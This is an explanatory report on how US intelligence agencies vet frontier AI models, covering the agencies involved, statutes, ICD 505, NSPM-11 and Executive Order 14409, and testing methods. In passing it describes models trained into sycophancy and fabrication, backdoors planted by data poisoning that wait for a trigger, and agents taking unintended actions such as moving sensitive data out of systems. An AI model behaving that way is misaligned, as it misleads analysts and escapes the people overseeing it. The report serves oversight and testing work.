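# How US intelligence agencies vet frontier AI models before using them

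## Who vets AI models for intelligence use, and what they look for

The United States intelligence community is a group of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which runs human sources abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. These agencies increasingly use commercial AI models, chiefly large language models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to search, translate and summarise what they collect and to draft reports. A few private companies build the most capable models, called frontier models, for customers of every kind. An agency that wants to use one on secret material has to find out whether it can trust a general-purpose product built by someone else. Vetting covers all the checks the agency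 makes before and after it approves a model for a given use.

Agencies vet models under pressure to move fast. A presidential directive of June 2026 told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). CIA Director John Ratcliffe said his agency could not "wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech", the journalist DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

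### Analytic and operational use

How much checking a model needs depends on its job. Analytic use means helping people understand information by searching, translating and summarising intercepts or drafting assessments. Operational use means helping them take action, such as breaking into a network, defending one, or choosing targets for a strike.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also said the agency would next add AI "coworkers" to its analytic software to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's standards. He promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise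 may be hard to keep, because key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and drafting them involves some of the thinking. The NSA is interested in using AI at an earlier stage. In September its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, spoke of using AI to triage far more of the data the agency collects, as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

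The best public example of operational use is the NSA's work with Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) first reported the work in April. By August, current and former officials were saying that the NSA was using the model to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. Much less is public about targeting. An intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 in the U.S. Congress has one section on a review of how the intelligence community uses AI to support targeting, and another on clearly labelling AI outputs in that work.

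Some models also act as agents, meaning that software allows them to run commands, open files and contact other systems in pursuit of a goal. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. An agent's bad action may take effect before anyone can review it, unlike a bad summary, which an analyst may catch before it does harm. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data out of a system or breaking into one. The guidance covers incidents during training and evaluation, so evaluators need to contain agents even while testing them.

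### How a model gets onto a classified network

A language model begins as a huge set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next word in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to make the right word more likely. This rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, which is one cause of fabrication, where the model presents invented facts or sources as real. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it write its own, scores them, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. If the people who score the answers prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. This is a source of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Both faults can arise without an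 adversary, but an adversary who can plant material in the training data (data poisoning) can also change the model's behaviour, and may even leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

The agency then needs access to the finished model. It might use a service the company controls or run a version inside a government environment. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), limits this choice by requiring AI to run on information technology approved for the classification of the data it handles, such as a network cleared for secrets if the data is secret. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs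 Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Once the model is installed, the agency may fine-tune it, which means training it further on data the agency chooses. It may also connect the model to its own files through retrieval. Software searches a document store for passages relevant to the analyst's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Asking a question does not normally change the model's weights, but the documents, the user's permissions and the standing instructions can change from day to day, so a sound model can still give bad answers. For example, according to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the sources may be stale, poisoned or badly labelled, or the tool may reveal in a summary the contents of files that its user is not allowed to read. The vendor may also replace the model with a newer version that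 the earlier tests did not cover.

### Three questions that go by one name

"Vetting" can refer to three different inquiries, and a model may do well in one and badly in another.

One is capability assessment, which measures how much a model could help a skilled or malicious user do dangerous things, such as find and exploit software flaws or make a chemical weapon. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought the NSA into this work, and the agency now has a classified benchmark for cyber capability. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers might not learn how their models scored. The results are little help in deciding whether an agency should adopt a model, because a high score for hacking is a reason for caution about its release but may be the very reason an NSA cyber operator wants to use it.

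Another question is whether anyone has tampered with the model or its data. This concerns the model's integrity, in the computer-security sense of the word. Security specialists traditionally protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it works when needed). Congress used the same three words to define "counter-artificial intelligence" in a 2024 law, whose text appears in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*. The term covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to subvert any of these properties.

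The remaining question is whether the model's analysis is sound. Intelligence officers also call this integrity, by which they mean that analysis is objective, truthfully sourced and independent of what its reader would like to hear. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets these standards for analytic products. The CIA applied them in February 2026, when Ratcliffe ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised. According to the CIA (2026), the products fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The complaint was about the products' content and reasoning, and nobody alleged that an intruder had altered the files.

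A language model can easily have integrity in one sense and lack it in the other. Even if an agency verifies that every weight is exactly as the developer left it, the model may still cite a report that does not exist. A model with a backdoor may write careful, well-sourced assessments for a year before an input triggers it. Sometimes an attack causes the factual error, as when someone plants a forged document in a retrieval store and the model repeats a false statement from it in an assessment.

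The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could be read to include inventing a source. The next sentence limits the definition to practices that protect the systems from digital attacks, theft and damage. A model that makes things up without an attacker's involvement seems to fall outside it. It is therefore unclear whether agencies test for fabrication and sycophancy as seriously as they test for tampering, and the division of labour among the bodies involved does not settle the question.

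### Who does what

ODNI sets policy for the whole intelligence community. Jay Clayton, a former prosecutor and financial regulator, became its head, the Director of National Intelligence, on 3 August 2026 (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). In October he also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). In that role he may permit AI companies to set up their own safety and security standards body, according to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Clayton therefore oversees both the agencies that buy AI models and much of the government's dealings with their suppliers.

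Under the director, a Chief AI Officer for the intelligence community is responsible for a common framework for managing risk, guidance on data and a central registry of models. The annual defence act for fiscal 2026 added setting standards for testing AI to the officer's duties, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. ODNI's directive leaves the approval of individual models to the agencies, each of which has its own chief AI officer and must have its own process for deciding whether a given AI suits a given use. The directive does not apply to tests that an agency runs only to decide whether to buy a product, so the first trials of a model can take place outside its rules. The directive is based on a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump replaced in June 2026, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes.

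The NSA's AI Security Center handles security. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it on 28 September 2023, according to an Associated Press story published by Fortune as *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre brought together the NSA's scattered work on AI security. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, a Pentagon account published by the U.S. Army, describes it as the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Congress later wrote the centre into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which names two functions: providing guidance against counter-AI techniques, and promoting secure AI adoption among managers of national security systems and defence contractors. The NSA's director may close the centre, but no sooner than three years after the act.

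The NSA still called the centre the "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" in a release of 20 May 2026, in the agency's *News & Highlights*, but by 20 October was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre now deals only with machines cleverer than people. The NSA is also reorganising, and plans five new mission centres, one of them for AI, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026).

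A centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, handles civilian testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the department announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but this section uses CAISI throughout. CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour, though its public description mentions these only for adversaries' systems. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It works with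 the intelligence community on test methods, and in April it and the NSA were among the few agencies with access to Mythos, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, pays outside teams to work on problems that the agencies cannot yet solve. It has funded one programme on hidden backdoors, also called Trojans, and another on the unreliable output of language models. In April 2026 it released five more AI research efforts (IARPA, 2026). IARPA does not approve models for use.

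The agencies themselves buy the models, decide what to use them for and answer for the results. Their vetting workload is growing, because each added vendor brings another model to check, and Ellis said the CIA would buy from several vendors so that no single company could constrain it. The agencies also seem to bear much of the responsibility for sound analysis. The public descriptions of the NSA's centre and of CAISI mention neither fabrication nor sycophancy. ODNI's directive requires that AI, "when relevant", let staff comply with ICD 203 and the companion directive on sourcing, but it prescribes no test for this.

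### What the public record can show

The public can read the laws, the unclassified directives, IARPA's calls for proposals and many of the resulting research reports. These documents show what agencies must do and what scientists have learned to measure, but public knowledge of what agencies actually do comes mostly from officials' remarks and press reports, which offer little detail. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wants "access to all the models", but did not say which ones it uses or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased system. The *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), which the NSA director delivered to Congress in April, called AI research "a constant, not an exception" and did not mention testing. Neither the NSA nor ODNI responded when Axios asked about Mythos.

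The NSA's benchmark is classified. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On the civilian side, CAISI may also be publishing less. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such order did not stop all publication, since the centre's website carries news of its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

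ODNI's directive requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts in performance, and make the audit results available for review by their own personnel. It does not require anyone to publish the results, so an agency could check its models for invented sources every week without leaving a public record. Neither the directive nor a lack of published results shows whether an agency has audited or tested its models.

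## Find out what the law and policy require

The main statute on AI in the intelligence community is section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers war and national defence. Congress enacted it in December 2022, and the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, includes amendments from December 2023 and December 2025. Most of its requirements apply to the Director of National Intelligence, who has to write policies for the agencies to follow. The section mainly lists the subjects those policies have to cover, and it contains few instructions on which tests an official at the CIA or the NSA should run on a new model.

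### Monitoring, audits and attacks

The 2023 amendment added the provisions on testing. It gave the director a year to set the policies and requires a review or revision every year. The version in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* calls for "minimum guidelines" for evaluating the performance of models that agencies build or buy. It gives four examples of what the guidelines could cover. They could set the conditions for monitoring a model continuously, including when poor performance should lead the agency to retrain or retire it. They could explain how agencies should set performance objectives and, for purchased products, hold vendors to them by contract. They could specify how agencies should audit models and what documents auditors should receive. They could also set the conditions under which agencies should test a model for weakness against attacks on its "availability,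 integrity, or privacy".

Congress introduced these examples with the words "such as by", so a director could leave one of them out. The director also decides which models need testing for tampering and could define that group broadly or narrowly, so the law does not require agencies to test every model. Still, an attack is the only cause of failure that Congress singled out. An invented source would count as poor performance only if the agency had made accurate sourcing one of its objectives.

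The director must also set minimum documentation requirements for purchased products. These are harder to satisfy for a frontier model than for software an agency wrote itself, because the developer knows far more than the buyer about how the model was trained. Other standards must cover training data that has been filled in, altered or artificially generated. Agencies also need guidance on modifying models that other organisations trained, and on tracking which other systems depend on a model, since retraining it may disrupt them. All these policies must be consistent with ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which guide staff on whether and how to develop and use AI.

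### What Congress added in December 2025

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) became law on 18 December 2025. One of its eight divisions is the Intelligence Authorization Act for the same fiscal year, which has two sections relevant to testing.

Section 6603, which ETO AGORA reproduces, extends the director's policies "to the greatest extent possible" to models that are generally available to the public and that agencies host in classified environments. Agencies now use many frontier models this way. ODNI's directive largely exempts AI that is free to the public, if an agency has not modified it and uses it on the same terms as everyone else. A copy of a commercial model on a secret network would be unlikely to meet those conditions, and the new provision removes most of the remaining doubt about whether such a model is covered.

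The section also requires standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". A tool that translates foreign newspapers would presumably need less testing than one that picks out vehicles for a possible strike. The standards must include benchmarks and methods for nine qualities: performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The section does not define any of them. Some are easy to test, such as performance in translation, where a tester can count errors, but it is much less obvious how to score a model for appropriateness.

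Congress named three use cases for the standards: machine translation, object detection (finding where things are in an image) and object recognition (working out what they are). For each, a tester can prepare the right answers in advance and compare the model's output with them. For example, a linguist can translate a passage by hand, or an imagery analyst can mark every vehicle in a photograph. Testers can't check an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions this way when it is written. Congress introduced the three use cases with the word "including", so the standards may also cover written analysis, and testing for fabrication could come under efficacy or trustworthiness. But the list doesn't require the responsible officer to go that far, and the section sets no deadline for the standards.

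Section 6603 separately requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to set standards for a secure computing environment, at one or more levels of classification, where agencies can test models before buying them. Without one, an agency must either test a model on unclassified material, which may differ a good deal from the intercepts and agent reports the model will later handle, or put an unproven product on a secret network. The provision leaves the choice of tests to others. An accompanying rule bars anyone from using the new powers to make a vendor favour a particular viewpoint.

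The other section is the closest current law comes to a direct order to test. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), each agency head "shall track and evaluate performance" of the AI that the agency buys or builds, along with the other eight qualities. The duty applies to every use, including written analysis. But Congress specified no method, passing score or report on the results, so an agency could comply with either a serious programme of tests or a short annual review.

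Under Section 6602, by 18 December 2026 the intelligence community's Chief Information Officer must also identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could adopt with little change, and each agency must adopt a policy to promote sharing code, models and weights. Congress did not list test results among the things to share, so an agency that receives a model from another may have to repeat the testing. It would need to repeat some of it anyway if it planned to use the model for a different purpose.

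The act makes the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, or another officer the director chooses, responsible for the testing standards. Avril Haines, the director under President Biden, appointed a Chief AI Officer, but no statute creates the post. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear in July 2026 whether anybody held it. Clayton may have given the task to another officer without announcing it. If he has not, the main statutory duty to write tests may be assigned to a vacant post.

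### ODNI's directive and the memorandum behind it

Haines signed ICD 505, ODNI's directive on AI, on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and a few weeks after the statutory deadline for the director's policies. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's orders ending diversity programmes. The directive gives agencies duties on some of the subjects that the statute sets out in general terms, and several of these duties directly affect testers.

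According to ODNI, agencies must have a process for responding to "unexpected, inaccurate, or unintentionally biased" outputs and deciding who is accountable for them. They must also tell users how to report problems and must deal with performance that falls outside what they expected. Of the public requirements, this comes closest to covering fabrication, since an invented source clearly counts as an inaccurate output. But the process depends on somebody noticing the error, and a made-up report with a plausible title and date can be hard to spot. The directive leaves bias in analysis to ICD 203.

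In classified work, each agency's AI officer must also determine whether a model could "reveal or recreate" classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of any of that data, unless established guidance allows different markings. An agency that fine-tuned a model on top secret reports might then have to treat even an answer about the weather as top secret. Testers need the AI officer's approval before they attack a model to check for this risk, for example by trying to make it reproduce its training data.

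The directive also requires an agency to give the community's Chief AI Officer at least 30 days' notice if it expects to change its AI in a way that could seriously harm another agency's work. People who receive intelligence data that AI has produced or substantially influenced should be told so, perhaps through a watermark, unless secrecy prevents it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI's findings. These are sensible protections against a bad answer, but they apply after the agency has accepted the model.

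ICD 505 relies heavily on a Biden-era order, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), for the checks an agency should make before using AI. The memorandum, officially the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came with a separate framework for managing risk. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. ICD 505 requires the intelligence community's own risk framework to incorporate all three, and requires agencies to assess the impact of their AI in line with NSM-25. An agency may waive a minimum practice but must report the waiver to the community's Chief AI Officer within three days.

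On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that replaced NSM-25 and rescinded its "associated guidance". The minimum practices in ICD 505 therefore largely refer to a framework that no longer has force. The directive's other rules, on audits, inaccurate outputs and classified data, do not depend on NSM-25, and the directive has a separate legal basis in the statute. The new memorandum requires agencies to update their policies once new guidance exists, and ODNI does not appear to have published a revised directive. In the meantime, an agency could keep following the old practices voluntarily or conclude that it no longer has to.

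In November 2024, ODNI also disclosed interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build many products. According to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*, this guidance recognised the principles of the NSM-25 framework too, so the same uncertainty applies to it.

### The testing duties in NSPM-11

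The replacement is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role, and is separate from the executive order of 2 June on measuring models' hacking ability. The memorandum groups its policies under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Testing falls mainly under assurance. There, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies must also take rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of their systems.

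The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so whether a model counts as reliable depends largely on what the agency requires. A drafting tool that invents sources could pass a reliability test if the agency requires only that it always return an answer within ten seconds. If the agency requires that every report the tool cites exists, an invented citation is a failure, and the test has to check for it.

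Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. A tester might try a translation model on a poor recording, or on a dialect that rarely appears in its training data. The definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a model that fabricates at the same rate everywhere would be robust in this sense.

A system is steerable if people can shape how it works internally so that it pursues the goals they choose, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it. An agency needs both, especially for AI agents. For analysis, steerability also carries a risk, because a model that readily adopts its user's objectives might just as readily adopt the user's conclusions. A model with a good steerability score could therefore still be sycophantic and offer little resistance to an analyst who has already decided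 what a report should find.

Two orders in NSPM-11 should turn these definitions into procedures. One gives the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA's director and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 120 days to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, along with guidance on baseline security practices. The strategy's stated purpose is to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems, so despite its general title it is mostly about attacks and security failures.

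The other order concerns test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does the job its users need. A summarising tool could meet every requirement for speed and length but fail validation because it drops caveats that analysts rely on. NSPM-11 gives the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard TEVV methods for national security.

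The order names only one subject that the methods must cover, "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". This seems to mean checking that a highly protected system matches its approved design and continues to do so. The methods can cover other subjects, and ODNI could use its part in the work to add tests of analysis. The president's assistant for science and technology and the National Cyber Director then review the methods, but neither is responsible for the quality of intelligence reports.

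The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly, covering unintentional losses of performance and technical malfunctions as well as attacks, so the term could include responding to a model that starts inventing sources after an update. No order in the public text uses the term, but the classified annex that the memorandum calls for may use it.

### What officials have delivered

It is unclear whether the NSA and ODNI met the October deadline for the TEVV methods. The lack of a public version would be weak evidence that they missed it, because the memorandum provides for review before publication, for publication only "where appropriate", and for versions at different levels of classification.

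A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due earlier, on 3 September. The White House assigned it to the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* shows that the committee normally works on cybersecurity, and sets out its structure and the NSA director's role as National Manager for national security systems. The new policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate and include reporting requirements. It could restore some of what disappeared with NSM-25, but the public record does not confirm that it has been released. The classified annex was due the same day.

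ODNI was working on its own rules before the memorandum. In March 2026 an ODNI official said the office was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*. The official also mentioned a shared repository of authorisations, which might spare agencies from repeating one another's security approvals. The article does not indicate what tests the framework would contain. Tulsi Gabbard was director at the time, and Clayton may have changed the plan since he took over in August.

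### What Congress may add

The Senate and House intelligence committees both approved authorisation bills for fiscal 2027 in or just before the summer. The Senate committee passed its version in May by 14 votes to 3, according to Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate bill covers testing in more detail than the House bill.

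Section 703 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to set up a process for reviewing each agency's test methods and benchmarks. The officer would have to ensure that these keep pace with the capabilities and effects of the systems being tested. This would help because a benchmark that was difficult for the models of 2025 may be useless for testing those of 2026. The section would also require a process for tracking AI incidents in every agency, but only incidents that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Agencies would not have to log a case in which a model fabricated a source during normal work.

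The Senate bill would also give the Director of National Intelligence a year to review how AI agents prove their identity and gain access to information. The Director would then issue policy on their use, which would have to consider logging what agents do and reversing unauthorised actions. The bill's definition of an agent excludes software that only produces information or advice for a person to act on, such as most drafting assistants.

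Another provision would create a test-bed at the NSA's AI Security Center. Private and academic researchers could use it at a subsidised rate to study AI security, including by testing companies' models before release if the companies agreed. Federal agencies could pay to use it. A further section would require the director to report to Congress every 180 days on new uses of AI that the agencies are considering. The classified reports would list the tests carried out, the tests still needed, and whether the agencies have the money for them. Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* lists the reporting requirement among five amendments he added to the bill.

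The bill comes closest to testing whether analysis is sound where lives are at stake. It would require the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole community, to study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors into the information behind lethal strikes. The council would have to identify where errors arise and what causes them. IARPA would study how AI could lead to an accidental escalation with a foreign power, for example through judgements that fail to weigh alternative explanations. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains that the bill would also write ICD 203 into law. That would strengthen the standard for finished reports but would not create a test for the models that help to write them.

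The bill's cuts include abolishing the post of intelligence community Chief Data Officer, which could cause trouble because ICD 505 makes that officer responsible for standards on documenting training data. The director would still have a statutory duty to set such standards, but someone else would have to do the work.

The House bill would write the Chief AI Officer's post into law, which would resolve the uncertainty about whether the post exists. It would also expand the AI Security Center's role and significantly increase funding for frontier models, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The committee's summary lists no new duty to test the models.

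### The argument over the new memorandum

The administration defends NSPM-11 by arguing that the old rules slowed agencies down while adversaries moved ahead. The White House says NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors, leaving troops exposed. On this view, assurance and accountability do not need a long list of procedures, because commanders and agency heads already answer for what their organisations do. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* was more favourable, presenting the memorandum as a step towards modernising defence and intelligence institutions.

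The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, has no equivalent of the old framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the memorandum requires AI use to respect the Constitution and privacy law, but says it gives agencies little information on how to do so. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", when the law also protects many non-citizens.

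EPIC is right that the public text has no comparable framework. NSPM-11 forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, but it sets no minimum risk-management practices and does not single out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny. Whether the gap lasts depends on the governance policy and the annex, neither of which existed when EPIC wrote in June.

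Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memo. In his essay for *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, he approves of the emphasis on human responsibility but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The continuity is clearer in the principles than in the procedures, since a rule can make a commander accountable for a tool without specifying how to check it.

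Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the Biden framework relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST, whereas the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. He thinks the standard is precise but "only as good as the means to verify it". He wants Congress to write the assurance mechanisms into law and fund staff, computing power and independent evaluation. NSPM-11 includes plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it.

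This is probably the most useful criticism for an agency that has to vet a model, although the definitions are not precise about analysis. An evaluator could build an excellent test range and still not know how many invented sources make a model unreliable. EPIC, Horowitz and Nguyen mainly address rights, control and security, and none of them discusses fabrication or sycophancy.

### The requirements by subject

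Existing requirements are most specific about tampering. Several could also cover whether a model's analysis is sound, but usually only if an agency or the officer writing the standards decides they should.

| Requirement | Source | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Measure frontier models' hacking ability | Executive Order 14409 | Capability |
| Guidelines for monitoring performance and for retraining or retiring models | 50 U.S.C. 3334m(b) | Sound analysis, if the agency makes accuracy an objective |
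| Guidelines on how to audit models | 50 U.S.C. 3334m(b) | Tampering or sound analysis, depending on the audit |
| Conditions for testing against attacks on availability, integrity or privacy | 50 U.S.C. 3334m(b) | Tampering |
| Documentation for purchased products and artificial training data | 50 U.S.C. 3334m(b) | Mainly tampering, though it can also help to explain errors |
| Testing standards for nine qualities, in proportion to risk | Section 6603 | Potentially all three; the named uses are translation and image work |
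| Standards for a secure place to test before purchase | Section 6603 | Any of the three, depending on the tests |
| Tracking and evaluation of AI performance by each agency head | Section 6602(e) | Sound analysis, with no set method |
| A process for responding to inaccurate outputs | ICD 505 | Sound analysis, after someone notices an error |
| AI that lets staff meet analytic and sourcing standards, when relevant | ICD 505 | Sound analysis, with no set test |
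| A check on whether a model could reveal classified data | ICD 505 | Confidentiality, which is closest to tampering |
| AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | NSPM-11, section 2(c) | Tampering, and sound analysis if the agency requires it |
| A joint strategy for risk management and assurance | NSPM-11, section 5(e) | Mainly tampering |
| Standard TEVV methods | NSPM-11, section 5(f) | Tampering at least; the full scope is not public |

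## Get access to the model and measure its capabilities

An agency cannot meet most of these requirements until its testers can use the model, and how much they learn depends on what the developer provides. Defense One pointed out that the NSA might obtain a model only to test the security of classified networks. Testers also need to know whether the model comes with its safeguards on and whether they will get its weights and a record of its training.

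### What testers can do with each level of access

A tester using ordinary queries sends the model questions, often thousands of them by program, and reads the answers. An agency can use this method without special help from the developer to test for fabrication (whether the reports the model cites exist) and sycophancy (whether it changes a correct answer when the user objects). Queries are less useful for finding the limits of a model's hacking ability, because a commercial model will usually refuse to attack a network, and the tester can't tell whether it could have done so. The company may also be able to read the questions, which is a problem if they reveal what the agency is interested in.

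Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards to measure its dangerous abilities properly. Developers train models to refuse some requests and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. They can weaken either for a trusted tester, and AI companies have given CAISI versions with weaker guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Results from these versions are closer to what a criminal could get by tricking the ordinary version into cooperating. But training a model to stop refusing may also change its other behavior, so an agency should measure fabrication on the version its analysts will use.

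Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own isolated machines, where the company can't see the tests. They can record the model's internal calculations as it answers, which many methods of looking for backdoors require. They can also fine-tune it to see whether a little extra training brings out an ability it doesn't normally show. And they can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file to check later that nobody has altered it. Companies that sell closed models guard their weights because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without payment or permission. A company might install its model in a government data centre without letting the agency's staff inspect the weights.

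Testers can learn little from a model's weights about where its training data came from. For that they need the training records, which list the data's sources and describe how the developer filtered the data and scored the model's answers. Testers can use these records to check whether a benchmark's questions were also in the training data, in which case a good score may only show that the model memorized the answers. The records can also help them trace a fault to its cause. Testers still have to run the model, because a developer can follow a careful procedure and still produce a model that cites sources that don't exist.

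### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The government's main programme for getting early access to models comes from the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's third section assigned the programme to the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to the White House text, they had 60 days to do three things.

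They had to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The details are secret, but public hacking benchmarks tend to work in a similar way to one another. The tester gives the model a practice target, such as a program with a known flaw or a small network of dummy machines, along with tools for writing and running code. The model tries to break in, and software checks whether it succeeded, for example by looking for the contents of a file that only an intruder could read. The tester then moves on to harder targets. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, and the same model may score much higher with better tools or more time.

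The officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Finally, they had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer. The government's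 access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insiders who might misuse or steal the model. The order does not specify whether developers should provide weights, training records or a version with reduced safeguards.

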